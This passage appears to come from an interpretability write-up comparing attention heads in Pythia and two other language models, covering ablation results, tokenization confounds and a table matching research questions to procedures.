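Pythia has the clearest example of the first pattern, a head that gives the right name 20 times as much attention as the repeated one. The best heads in the other two models reach ratios of 4 and 8. Removing these heads lowered accuracy in the other two models but raised it by 7 points in Pythia. That gain is close to the normal variation for random heads, so it shows only that Pythia can maintain its accuracy without these heads, not that they do harm.

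Tokenization can't directly explain these differences, because every word in the prompts was one token in all three models. The models also differ in training data and architecture, but three models are too few to separate those causes. A head can also look unnecessary when it is removed because another head does the same work. When the study removed Pythia's heads for the right name and the repeated name together, accuracy fell by 53 points, more than when it removed either group alone, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one.

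### Choosing a procedure

The choice depends on whether the claim is about where heads attend, what they do or how two whole models are related:

| Question | Procedure | What still depends on the tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Do heads link the same words in a given type of sentence? | Prompts in which every word is one token in all models | Which words qualify, mostly common ones |
| Do both families have heads that copy? | Induction score on shared single-token words, or retrieval score averaged by word | Easier copying of later fragments |
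| Which head in one model corresponds to a head in the other? | One-to-one matching, checked on a second measure | The measure used for matching, if it averages over tokens |
| Does one model descend from another? | Attention fingerprint | The size of each fingerprint value |
| Does a detector trained on some models work on others? | A learned comparison that ignores head order | Windows and thresholds counted in tokens |
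| Do two similar heads do the same job? | Removing them, alone and in groups, on the same prompts | The words that the prompts can contain |

None of these methods replaces pooling for questions about rare names, numbers or whole documents. Single-token prompts exclude such text, and the scores and fingerprints do not show how a head distributes its attention across it.
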